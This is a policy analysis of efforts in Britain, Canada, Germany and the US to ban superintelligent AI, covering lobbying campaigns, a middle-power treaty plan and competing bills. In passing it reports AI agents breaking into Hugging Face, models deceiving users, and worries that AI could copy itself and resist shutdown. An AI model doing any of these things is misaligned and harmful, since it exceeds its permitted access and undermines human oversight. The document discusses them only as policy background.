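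In September he had promised to put AI "centre stage" at the G20 and then develop a new global code. The G20 is a better place to seek a treaty than Westminster, because the United States and China are both members. But it works by consensus and its declarations aren't legally binding, so the country chairing it can choose the subject but decide little else. Burnham's four principles also leave out the campaign's central demand, because a company could follow them all and still try to build superintelligence, provided it could show that people would stay in control.

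### A power to halt models

The day before Lake's debate, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a plan for regulation without a ban. Labour's Liam Byrne chairs the committee, whose eleven MPs come from three parties. It found ten gaps in British law. For instance, AISI has no legal right to examine a model before its release and depends on companies' goodwill. Companies have no duty to report incidents, controls on how they train models and use unreleased ones internally are too weak, and nobody has the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

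The committee recommended ways to close each gap. Its aim is very different from Sobel's, since it wants people to trust AI so that the whole economy adopts it faster. Under its plan, companies could keep building more powerful systems as long as they handled the risks. But both plans include a power to stop dangerous activity, protection for whistleblowers and a role for Britain in seeking an international agreement. A government that carried out the committee's plan would therefore have part of what it needed to enforce a ban.

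The committee faces the same obstacle. Its report says companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law. The committee has therefore asked for evidence on how Britain could help secure a global convention on AI safety during its G20 presidency.

### Did the ban campaign make regulation easier to propose?

An extreme demand can make a moderate one look reasonable. A minister who has just refused to threaten AI executives with life in prison may see the power to halt one dangerous model as mild. The dates allow for this effect, since the committee reported ten weeks after Sobel introduced his bill.

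But the people who asked for regulation gave other reasons. Four days before Sobel's speech, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), cites the OpenAI agents that in July had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Byrne's committee opened its inquiry in October after resignations at AI companies and testimony from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The summary of its November report mentions neither superintelligence nor Sobel's bill.

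People with other concerns had also called for an AI law before the bill appeared. In a Lords debate on 4 June, recorded by Parallel Parliament, a speaker quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute's view that the government's approach was chronically insufficient. The speaker wanted labels on AI content and protection for artists whose work companies had used without payment.

The campaigns for a ban and for regulation involve some of the same politicians. Sobel chairs Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members include Desmond Swayne, another supporter of ControlAI's statement. On 14 September the committee called for a new AI law and an oversight body "with teeth" (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*). But its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (Joint Committee on Human Rights, 2026), is mostly about matters such as discrimination,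 privacy and access to redress. The committee approved the report the day after Sobel introduced his bill, so it must have done nearly all the work before then.

In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Sobel wanted one law that would make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal and create a system for monitoring developers. He never treated a ban and a regulator as alternatives. ControlAI's statement also asks for binding regulation. The campaign had openly promoted regulation for more than a year, so its help to that cause does not seem accidental.

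The best evidence that the letter had some effect is the government's response on 8 September, when ministers rejected the ban but said they were looking at narrower measures. Even this evidence is weak, because Narayan had told Parliament the day before that he would consider stronger protections for autonomous AI systems, citing the summer's incidents. The G20 plan is weak evidence too. Burnham's conference promise came after the letter, but a prime minister about to chair the G20 in 2027 had plenty of other reasons to choose AI as a subject. On 30 November he credited AISI, conversations with other leaders and the AI companies themselves, some of which had told him that intervention was needed.

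The incidents and warnings of 2026 are enough to explain both the committee's report and Burnham's change of tone. ControlAI may still have helped by briefing so many lawmakers beforehand, because an MP who already knew why people worry about losing control of AI would have understood the July break-in more quickly. Testing this would require comparing whether the lawmakers ControlAI briefed pushed harder for regulation than their colleagues did, and nobody appears to have done that yet.

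## Canada, Germany and the plan for a coalition of middle powers

A British ban would not bind companies in California or Hangzhou, so ControlAI wants several governments to act together and has begun privately briefing lawmakers in other parliaments, as it did in Westminster. It has made the most progress in Canada, where lawmakers have signed a call for an international ban on superintelligence, which the British statement does not include.

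### One researcher in Ottawa

Samuel Buteau, who previously worked on AI safety with Yoshua Bengio at Mila, Quebec's AI institute, leads the Canadian campaign. lgonza reports in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* that one staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI puts the total at more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and says Buteau briefed 34 of them in February 2026.

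The campaign has briefed more than a quarter of Canada's lawmakers (343 MPs and 105 senators). One person has briefed about 13 lawmakers a month, while the three or so people who do this work in Britain averaged between three and four meetings a month each. The British team also had to organise debates and an amendment, which may explain part of the difference.

ControlAI has also testified before the House committees on ethics and industry and the Senate committees on human rights and on transport and communications. Andrea Miotti says ControlAI's work led to a series of hearings, whose witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and the machine-learning researcher David Krueger. The ethics committee's study covered AI regulation in general, so ControlAI may have influenced the choice of witnesses more than the decision to hold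 a study.

On 1 December 2025 that committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run the AI safety company Conjecture. Leahy advises ControlAI, and Alfour helped found it. According to the Canadian House of Commons transcript, *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2025), Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, begin negotiating an international ban, and prevent anyone from developing superintelligence on Canadian soil.

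Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative MP, asked whether Canada would fall behind if it stopped and others didn't. Alfour, who had 20 seconds to reply, said that stopping would not hurt Canada, because no country could control a superintelligence and any country that built one would endanger itself. Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, said she found the testimony very disturbing and asked whether countries could avoid the risks if they all worked together. Alfour thought they could, though he expected that precursors, such as automated AI research, would be hard to monitor.

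### A stronger statement with fewer names

ControlAI launched its Canadian statement in early June 2026 with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. The signatories want Canada to make protection from superintelligence, "at home and abroad", a national security priority. They also want it to negotiate an international ban, with a "trust but verify" system for checking that countries comply.

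The British signatories asked only for binding regulation, which their government had already promised and could deliver with a licensing law. To meet the Canadian demand, a minister would have to start negotiating a ban. The Canadian text also defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. ControlAI's supporters used nearly the same definition in their British kill-switch amendment.

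But the Canadian text is less careful about the evidence. It says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The 2023 statement, which Leahy quoted accurately to the ethics committee, said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories did not say the dangers were equally large.

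At the launch, ControlAI named supporters including three Liberal MPs, four Conservative MPs, an independent MP and four senators. The three Liberals, Judy Sgro, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, have all served in cabinet. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a pro-independence party that runs candidates only in Quebec. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* lists three more senators.

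The Bloc's collective signature accounts for much of the total. ControlAI named 13 people, so at least 18 of the more than 30 supporters must be Bloc MPs whom Champoux signed for. A whole party's backing is valuable, and ControlAI has nothing like it in Britain, but it probably reflects a party decision rather than 18 MPs being persuaded individually. Without the Bloc, about a dozen of the more than 120 lawmakers Buteau had briefed signed, compared with nearly one in two in Britain. The comparison is unfair to Buteau, because many of his meetings took place before there was a statement to sign, but it suggests that an explicit ban is harder to win support for.

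The Canadian government does not appear to have taken up the demand. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, the country's first minister for AI, said he would put less emphasis on regulation and more on AI's economic benefits. An earlier bill, C-27, would have created a commissioner for AI and data, but it died before Parliament could pass it. The Bloc MP Luc Thériault complained in committee that members wanted to question Solomon, "but he does not want to meet with us" (quoted on openparliament.ca).

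Agreeing has since become harder diplomatically. By September the heads of some of the largest AI companies were calling for action, which Donald Trump vehemently opposed, according to *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026). Most of Canada's exports go to the United States, so a prime minister who campaigned for a ban would be starting a dispute with the country's main customer.

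### Germany and the rest of the G7

The German campaign is much smaller. In March 2026 Andrea Miotti wrote that ControlAI had briefed more than 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany together, up from about 50, with one staff member in each country. Most of them were probably Canadian, given Buteau's numbers. In April ControlAI's German page listed a single supporter, the Social Democrat Matthias David Mieves. The page still included a statement that "Canada should negotiate" the ban and an invitation for members of the House of Lords to sign, so ControlAI had evidently not finished adapting it for Germany.

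Germany requires lobbyists to sign up to a public register. ControlAI's entry in the Bundestag lobby register (2026), dated 19 January 2026, describes its aim as safety standards and oversight for advanced AI and does not mention a ban. The entry for a freelance adviser who works for ControlAI, in the Bundestag lobby register's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), is more direct. It describes contacting members, their staff and ministry officials to explain the risks of superintelligence, but lists no law that the adviser wants to change.

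PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), also in the register, calls for Germany to work through the EU and the UN for a ban under international law, with an agency like the IAEA to approve training runs. Governments could lift the ban only if scientists broadly agreed that development was safe and the public strongly supported it.

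German politicians took up AI safety that autumn, but nothing shows that either group caused this. On 14 September Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Greens in the Bundestag, responded to warnings about human extinction by demanding quick political action and a moratorium on new AI applications, which differs from a halt on superintelligence (*Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen* (2026)). Later that month, members from several parties asked for more safety and independence in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Hausding, 2026) describes a Green motion to limit the risks of powerful AI, which the Bundestag scheduled for a first, half-hour debate on 13 November.

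The wish for independence may make Germany less willing to support a halt. The American order that made Anthropic suspend its newest models in June 2026 was aimed at foreign users. Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, another Green motion, cites American action that month over the use of those models as a reason to make Europe a centre of AI. A government that fears losing access to American AI can try to get everyone to stop, but it can also try to build its own, which would bring jobs.

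ControlAI plans to expand into France, Italy and Japan, the remaining G7 countries. Alfour told the Canadian committee that ControlAI had also engaged lawmakers in the EU, but gave no numbers.

### Why a middle power might want a ban

A strategy paper that ControlAI published with Conjecture helps explain its choice of countries. The paper sets out how middle powers could begin a treaty without the United States or China. The argument for doing so starts from the middle powers' weakness.

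*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier work by the same team, assumes that AI will eventually do most AI research. Whoever has the best AI would then improve it fastest, and their lead would grow until they could dominate everyone else. Middle powers can't win such a race. American private investment in AI was nearly $286 billion in 2025, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* concludes that no coalition of middle powers could come near American spending. That would leave middle powers with what the team calls the "Vassal's Wager", which means siding with a superpower and hoping it still respects their sovereignty after it wins.

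Des Browne, the former defence secretary who signed ControlAI's British statement, argues that a ban would serve every state, including the superpowers. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, he writes that unlike nuclear weapons, which people control, a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being switched off. In his view, no state would gain from a technology that nobody can control and that would strip them all of sovereignty. He therefore wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition for a global prohibition.

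If superintelligence is uncontrollable, Browne is right, and a country that builds it first only loses sooner. But what a government does depends largely on how great it thinks the danger is. A president who sees a 70% chance of controlling superintelligence, and believes that control would bring lasting dominance, may decide to build it, especially if a rival seems likely to build it anyway. The chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which mentions that plan, uses game theory to examine whether a pause goes against a state's interests, and suggests that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

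Browne's conclusion is easier to defend for Canada or Germany than for the United States. If American engineers found a way to control superintelligence perfectly, the United States would gain enormously, while Canada would depend entirely on American goodwill. A middle power can therefore want a ban without believing that AI will kill everyone, which gives campaigners a second argument in Ottawa or Berlin.

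### How the coalition would work

Under the Conjecture and ControlAI plan, a group of countries would first sign an agreement that sets red lines for AI research and a penalty for crossing each one. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. These thresholds are meant to let the coalition exert real pressure without needing a superpower to join, and to ensure that no country bears the burden before enough others have signed.

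Members would then control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and limit imports of AI services from them. Inspection would follow a separate framework, such as the articles on chips and research in MIRI's draft agreement. Non-members could avoid the trade restrictions by accepting that framework.

If a country outside kept moving towards superintelligence, the members would raise the penalties together, from tighter export controls to sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could treat dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The hope is that the coalition would never have to go that far. As it grew, countries outside would lose more by staying out, until one superpower could badly damage the other by joining, which would leave the other alone against the rest of the world.

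The population requirement is harder to meet than the economic one. The EU, Britain, Canada and Japan together produce about a quarter of the world's output but have only about 8% of its people, and the agreement requires 20%. It would therefore not take effect even if every G7 country except the United States joined. To reach 20%, the coalition would need India, which has nearly 18% of the world's people, or several other large countries, such as Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. ControlAI's campaigns are all in rich Western countries, and India hosted the summit whose declaration praised voluntary measures by industry.

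The plan would also burden its members heavily from the first day. Most of the AI services that Canadians and Germans use are American, and the agreement would restrict those services. In Ottawa, Alfour said that no country should act against its own interests or bear the burden of restrictions while others went ahead. The 20% thresholds spread that burden among members but don't remove it, since the United States and China could go ahead until the pressure worked.

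Timing is another weakness, as the paper acknowledges. Diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough early on, but a superpower that believes it is close to superintelligence might accept almost any temporary loss for a chance of total victory. Anthropic's estimate that Claude was leading about a quarter of the company's research by August 2026 suggests that the early period may be ending, and the coalition has no member governments yet.

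### What the coalition could withhold

If Canada or Italy imposed sanctions on the United States, it would hurt itself more than the United States. The coalition would need something that the superpowers can't easily replace, and the best candidates are in the supply chain for advanced chips.

| Country | What its companies supply | Main weakness as a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips (TSMC) | Relies on American weapons to deter China |
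| Netherlands | All extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest circuits (ASML) | The machines need American parts and software |
| Germany | The mirrors for those machines (Zeiss) and their lasers (Trumpf) | Works only by stopping ASML |
| South Korea | Most of the fast memory in AI chips | An American company also makes it; relies on American troops |
| Japan | Most of the light-sensitive chemicals for printing chips | Relies on American troops |

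Britain and Canada, where ControlAI has had the most success, have no bottleneck of this kind. Germany has one, so its tiny campaign matters more than the number of signatures suggests. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have three of the best bottlenecks, but ControlAI's stated plan for expansion leaves them out because they are not in the G7.

In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan, a former head of policy work at Britain's AI Security Institute, examined whether ASML gives the Dutch government any power over Washington. Dylan interviewed former senior American and Dutch officials about their talks between 2022 and 2024 on sales to China. The United States wanted the Dutch to restrict ASML's older machines as well as the EUV ones, which China already couldn't buy.

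The Dutch had less success than it first seemed. They agreed to restrictions in January 2023 but let ASML keep shipping until January 2024, and China's share of the company's sales rose from 14% to 29% in a year. But the Dutch and American governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked licences when American officials noticed the surge in shipments. The United States also had a rule that let it control foreign goods made with American technology, which one official called a "pistol on the table". Officials gave several reasons for not using it sooner, mainly that President Biden wanted good relations with allies. None of the Americans mentioned fear of Dutch retaliation.

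Dylan thinks a middle power has leverage only if it controls something the larger power can't replace, would lose less from a cut-off than the larger power, and could survive the retaliation. ASML easily meets the first condition. But its light source comes from San Diego, it builds its machines under an American licence, and it depends on chips that American companies design. If the Dutch stopped deliveries, the United States could shut down ASML's production, and could then retaliate in finance or defence.

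This is good evidence about ordinary trade disputes, but weaker evidence about how a government would act if it believed extinction was at stake. Former American officials also have some reason to play down how much they needed the Dutch. One interviewee said that using ASML as a weapon would mean accepting more risk than the Dutch had been prepared to accept. ControlAI would presumably agree. It puts awareness first because it thinks governments won't take such risks until they are convinced of the danger.

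A larger coalition would do better on the second condition. If Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands all stopped supplying American companies, the AI industry would soon run short of new chips. But Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on the United States for their defence, so they are the least able to survive retaliation. The chips already in American data centres would also keep working. Stopping sales of EUV machines would take even longer to have an effect, because it would mainly prevent the construction of new factories. Withdrawing the ASML engineers who maintain existing machines would have an earlier effect.

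A cut-off would also mainly slow the United States and its suppliers, because China already can't buy EUV machines. No American government would accept that, and treaty advocates shouldn't want it either, because it would give Washington a reason to race harder. China could retaliate too. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, metals that European carmakers and electronics companies need.

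The United States would probably punish some members of the coalition less than others. It could offer one member an exemption from tariffs, or guaranteed access to the best AI models, in return for leaving. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about what the strategy would take, but thinks the strategy offers great rewards for defection and no way to back down. One of the paper's authors has conceded that the first version didn't deal with this kind of pressure, and suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties might hold the coalition together, but they would also make governments more reluctant to join.

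The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks a halt can work without every country, provided that the countries that join control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This plan is more plausible than the middle-power plan, but it needs the United States, whose companies design most of the chips and own most of the cloud.

Other strategists want middle powers to use their bargaining power for more modest goals. Forethought suggests that they secure access to frontier AI, build factories and other industries that powerful AI will need, and then bargain for a superintelligence that would refuse to crush them. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) propose that they compete at using AI well in their own governments and economies. Neither strategy would stop anyone from building superintelligence, so neither helps if Browne is right that nobody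 could control it. But a government could start either one alone, without first persuading India or giving up American AI.

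## The campaign for a ban in the United States

Any coalition of middle powers would eventually have to change US policy, and several groups are trying to do that directly. They have gathered signatures, briefed members of Congress and looked for people who might persuade the president. Since September 2026 they have also had a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence.

### A short statement with famous signatories

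The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". Its preamble describes superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

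The statement doesn't explain how anyone would measure consensus or buy-in, or who would decide whether they had been reached. It also doesn't mention a treaty. This vagueness makes it easier to sign, because people who hope for superintelligence in twenty years and people who never want it can both support the statement.

The first signatories included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, according to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group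 ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 signatures in all.

Later counts of signatures differ. The statement's own page has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Future of Life Institute's list of open letters gave 134,015 in June 2026, which is probably the more recent figure. That is a large number for a statement about a technology that doesn't exist yet, but smaller than the number Greenpeace's Climate Vote gathered in Britain alone.

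In March 2026 the institute helped to organise a second text, the Pro-Human AI Declaration, which covers much more than superintelligence. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) reports that it has 34 principles, including keeping humans in charge, avoiding concentrations of power and making companies accountable. Bannon, progressives, trade unions and faith groups backed it. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that AI was "the only issue" on which Bannon, Beck, Bernie Sanders and Ralph Nader were fighting for the same thing. They agree on these broad principles, but a law or treaty would require them to agree on details.

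### Congressional offices and the president's circle

ControlAI took its private briefings to Washington in mid-2025. The briefers ask for a global prohibition on superintelligence. ControlAI says it has since briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff, and describes the work as strictly non-partisan. Connor Leahy, who also testified in Ottawa, leads the Washington work.

Most of the people ControlAI briefed in Congress were staff. In one five-month period, with about one person doing the work, it met 18 members of Congress and briefed more than 90 congressional offices. That is about 3% of the 535 voting members met in person, and the offices of perhaps one in six. Its Canadian campaigner met lawmakers more than three times as fast. Members of Congress have far more staff than Canadian or British MPs do, and a visitor usually has to go through them first. Aides can't sponsor bills,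 but briefing them can still be useful because they draft bills and recommend how to vote.

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI would rather bypass Congress. Its founder, Rufo Guerreschi, argues that a treaty signed by a hundred countries would be worthless without the United States and China. He expects that China's president, Xi Jinping, would accept a treaty only if he helped to lead it. Xi has often called for global AI governance, so the open question is whether Donald Trump can be persuaded to join him. The coalition takes its name from a failed American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control.

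Guerreschi plans to reach about a dozen people who might influence Trump, so that they can persuade him. They include the vice-president, JD Vance, the technology investors Peter Thiel and Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman, and Bannon. The coalition has profiled them and others, including Pope Leo XIV, in a memo of more than 350 pages based on 517 articles and videos, and concluded that most of them are privately uneasy about the race to superintelligence. The pitch to Trump appeals to vanity as well as fear, by telling him that he could finish what Truman's government started when it presented the Baruch Plan on the day Trump was born.

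The coalition runs on volunteers and about $7,500 a month. When Guerreschi described it in early 2026, it had received $60,000 in total and had ten member organisations, including PauseAI Global. It had made one "persuasion tour" of the United States, in October 2025. Guerreschi doesn't report a meeting with any of the people the coalition hopes to win over.

The plan's advantage is that it targets someone who could start negotiations. But public interviews are weak evidence of private doubts, and someone can be uneasy about superintelligence without wanting a treaty. The clearest example is Bannon, who by September 2026 was publicly demanding limits on AI but also wanted to cut China off from American technology before anything else.

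### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On 15 September the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, an all-day event meant to convince Congress to work faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Several hundred people came. Sanders, the left-wing independent senator from Vermont, asked Trump to use his meeting with Xi the following week to negotiate a treaty that would pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

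Bannon spoke next. He thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and that "this is going to have to be executive action" (Stan, 2026, *Hit the brakes*). He also wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi, 2026, *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*).

Sanders's and Bannon's positions are hard to combine. Sanders wants a deal with Beijing, which would need Chinese inspectors, shared information about chips and some trust that each side will keep its word. Bannon would start with a quarantine that cuts connections with China, and he proposed no treaty to follow it. In principle, a government could restrict chip sales to China while negotiating, as Washington and Moscow negotiated arms treaties while restricting trade.

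The assembly showed that someone on the right could call for tough limits on AI from the same platform as Sanders. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed a pause on advanced AI the next day. Sanders had arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties that day, at which Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra were to speak for an hour, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

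### What the Sanders–Casar bill would do

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), an AI would count as superintelligent under the bill if it outperformed people at most kinds of mental work, or if it could devise and execute a plan to destroy humanity or strip people of power. The second test closely resembles MIRI's definition.

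Outperforming people at most mental work is a much lower threshold than the one in the Statement on Superintelligence, which requires AI to outperform everyone at essentially everything. It is still slightly higher than the sponsors' earlier threshold. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from 3 September, covered any system that could match people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could have argued that this described chatbots already on sale. The later wording is less open to that argument, but it still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

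The bill would ban anyone from building or deploying superintelligence in the United States, with no end date. It would also immediately pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 operations or more, according to Stan. That threshold is ten times MIRI's cap. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

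The bill's weak point is that the president chooses who runs a federal department. A president who disliked the pause could appoint a like-minded secretary, hire staff quickly and issue lenient rules, while one who wanted it to last could leave jobs empty. The Senate would have to confirm the secretary, which gives it some control, but the pause would still depend heavily on the White House.

If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, then two years into a pause a developer could match a 10^25-operation run with about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold. Developers could therefore keep making some progress legally during a long pause, unless the separate ban on superintelligence or the bill's rules on warning signs stopped them.

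Those rules cover what the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists an AI system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. Casar presented this as a ban on systems that show such traits. Taken literally, the ban would cover existing models, because they already deceive their users. Casar also said the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, so the department would presumably have to decide how much deception to allow.

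People who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a term the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the state dissolves the company. Sobel's British bill has a maximum of life in prison, but the American penalties would threaten more of the people such laws target, since most of the leading companies are within reach of American courts.

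*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, justifies the legislation partly with the companies' own promises. Meta and OpenAI had promised to stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate, and Anthropic had made a similar promise in 2023. Sanders and Casar say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep its promise. The announcement also cites the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

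### A national ban before a treaty

The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements that prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world, using tools such as export controls and coordination with allies. The new department would work on this with the State Department. The sponsors' summary doesn't set a deadline, name the countries that must join or describe any verification. Sobel's bill is more demanding on this point because it would require at least two ministerial meetings a year.

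The American ban would not depend on a treaty. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory pause in the United States without an international agreement. Many treaty advocates share this objection because they expect Chinese companies to catch up within months if only the United States stops.

Sanders compares the problem to the Cold War, when Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev, but Reagan hadn't stopped building missiles first. An American law might show Beijing that Washington was serious, and it would give American negotiators terms to propose to other countries. But it would also give up a bargaining chip, because China could benefit from the American pause without offering anything in return. A law that took effect only once China agreed to similar limits would avoid this, though it would let China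 decide whether the law ever applied.

### Who supports the ban

One sponsor is a Democrat and the other is an independent who sits with the Democrats. No Republican is known to have joined them. Forkast noted in early September that the proposal had no other cosponsors and read it as a legislative marker, a bill that stakes out a position without much hope of passing. The bill didn't have a number yet on the day of the launch, and no committee appears to have taken it up since. If it hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

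Some endorsements of the bill came from employees of AI companies. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI and thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking only for himself, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path. They don't speak for their colleagues, but their own jobs would be at risk if the bill passed.

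The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the bill's sponsors without endorsing the ban. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, wanted "a more measured approach", although three weeks earlier he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi.

### Three rival bills

By December 2026 Congress also had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI without banning superintelligence (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models tested and let the government block dangerous ones.

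| Proposal | Known sponsors | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Permanent ban, pause above 10^25 FLOP, then charters | Unveiled in September |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for a model's unintended harm to others | Discussion draft |
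| MONITOR Act | Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Introduced |

None of the four is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the ban, because it would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would not start for 18 months, and a company could still aim for superintelligence if it stayed within the limits. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released, but a developer could still use its most dangerous model to build the next one without ever releasing it.

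The three bills are stronger than what Congress was discussing in the summer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan introduced the first FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments for the largest developers, under uniform national standards that would avoid a patchwork of state rules. The act grew out of a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which became a bill in seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the draft had the best federal safety framework yet but would do more harm than good because it would override so many state laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

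Congress was already considering AI legislation when Sanders and Casar announced their plan, as the first FRONTIER Act had come six weeks earlier. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within days. On the day of the assembly, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The two newest bills appeared more than two months after the plan, so the ban could have made a licence look moderate by then.

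The summer's break-ins and the companies' own requests for rules are simpler explanations for the stronger bills. The sense of urgency had not produced laws either. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven bills had reached the House floor.

The evidence that the ban became a progressive cause, at least in Congress, is stronger. Sanders spoke of "AI oligarchs" and, at the assembly, called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". In June he had proposed a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A Republican who feared superintelligence might hesitate to sponsor a bill associated with these positions. The first FRONTIER Act had three Republicans among its six sponsors, the SAFE AI draft has one, and the ban appears to have none. Republican support seems to fall as the restrictions get tougher, though the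 sponsors' politics and the president's opposition could explain the pattern equally well.

Not all Democrats have followed Sanders either. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates in 2028, responded to the September alarm with plans for regulation and independent oversight. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wanted an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards", which would fall short of a ban.

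Treaty advocates would need many Republican votes, because the Senate can approve a treaty only by a two-thirds majority. The Future of Life Institute's coalition, which includes Bannon and Beck, could help win them. The Sanders–Casar bill doesn't seem to have broken that coalition, and Republicans remain willing to support milder rules, but the bill so far hasn't won votes for a halt from conservatives who are uneasy about AI.

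### What the polls can and can't show

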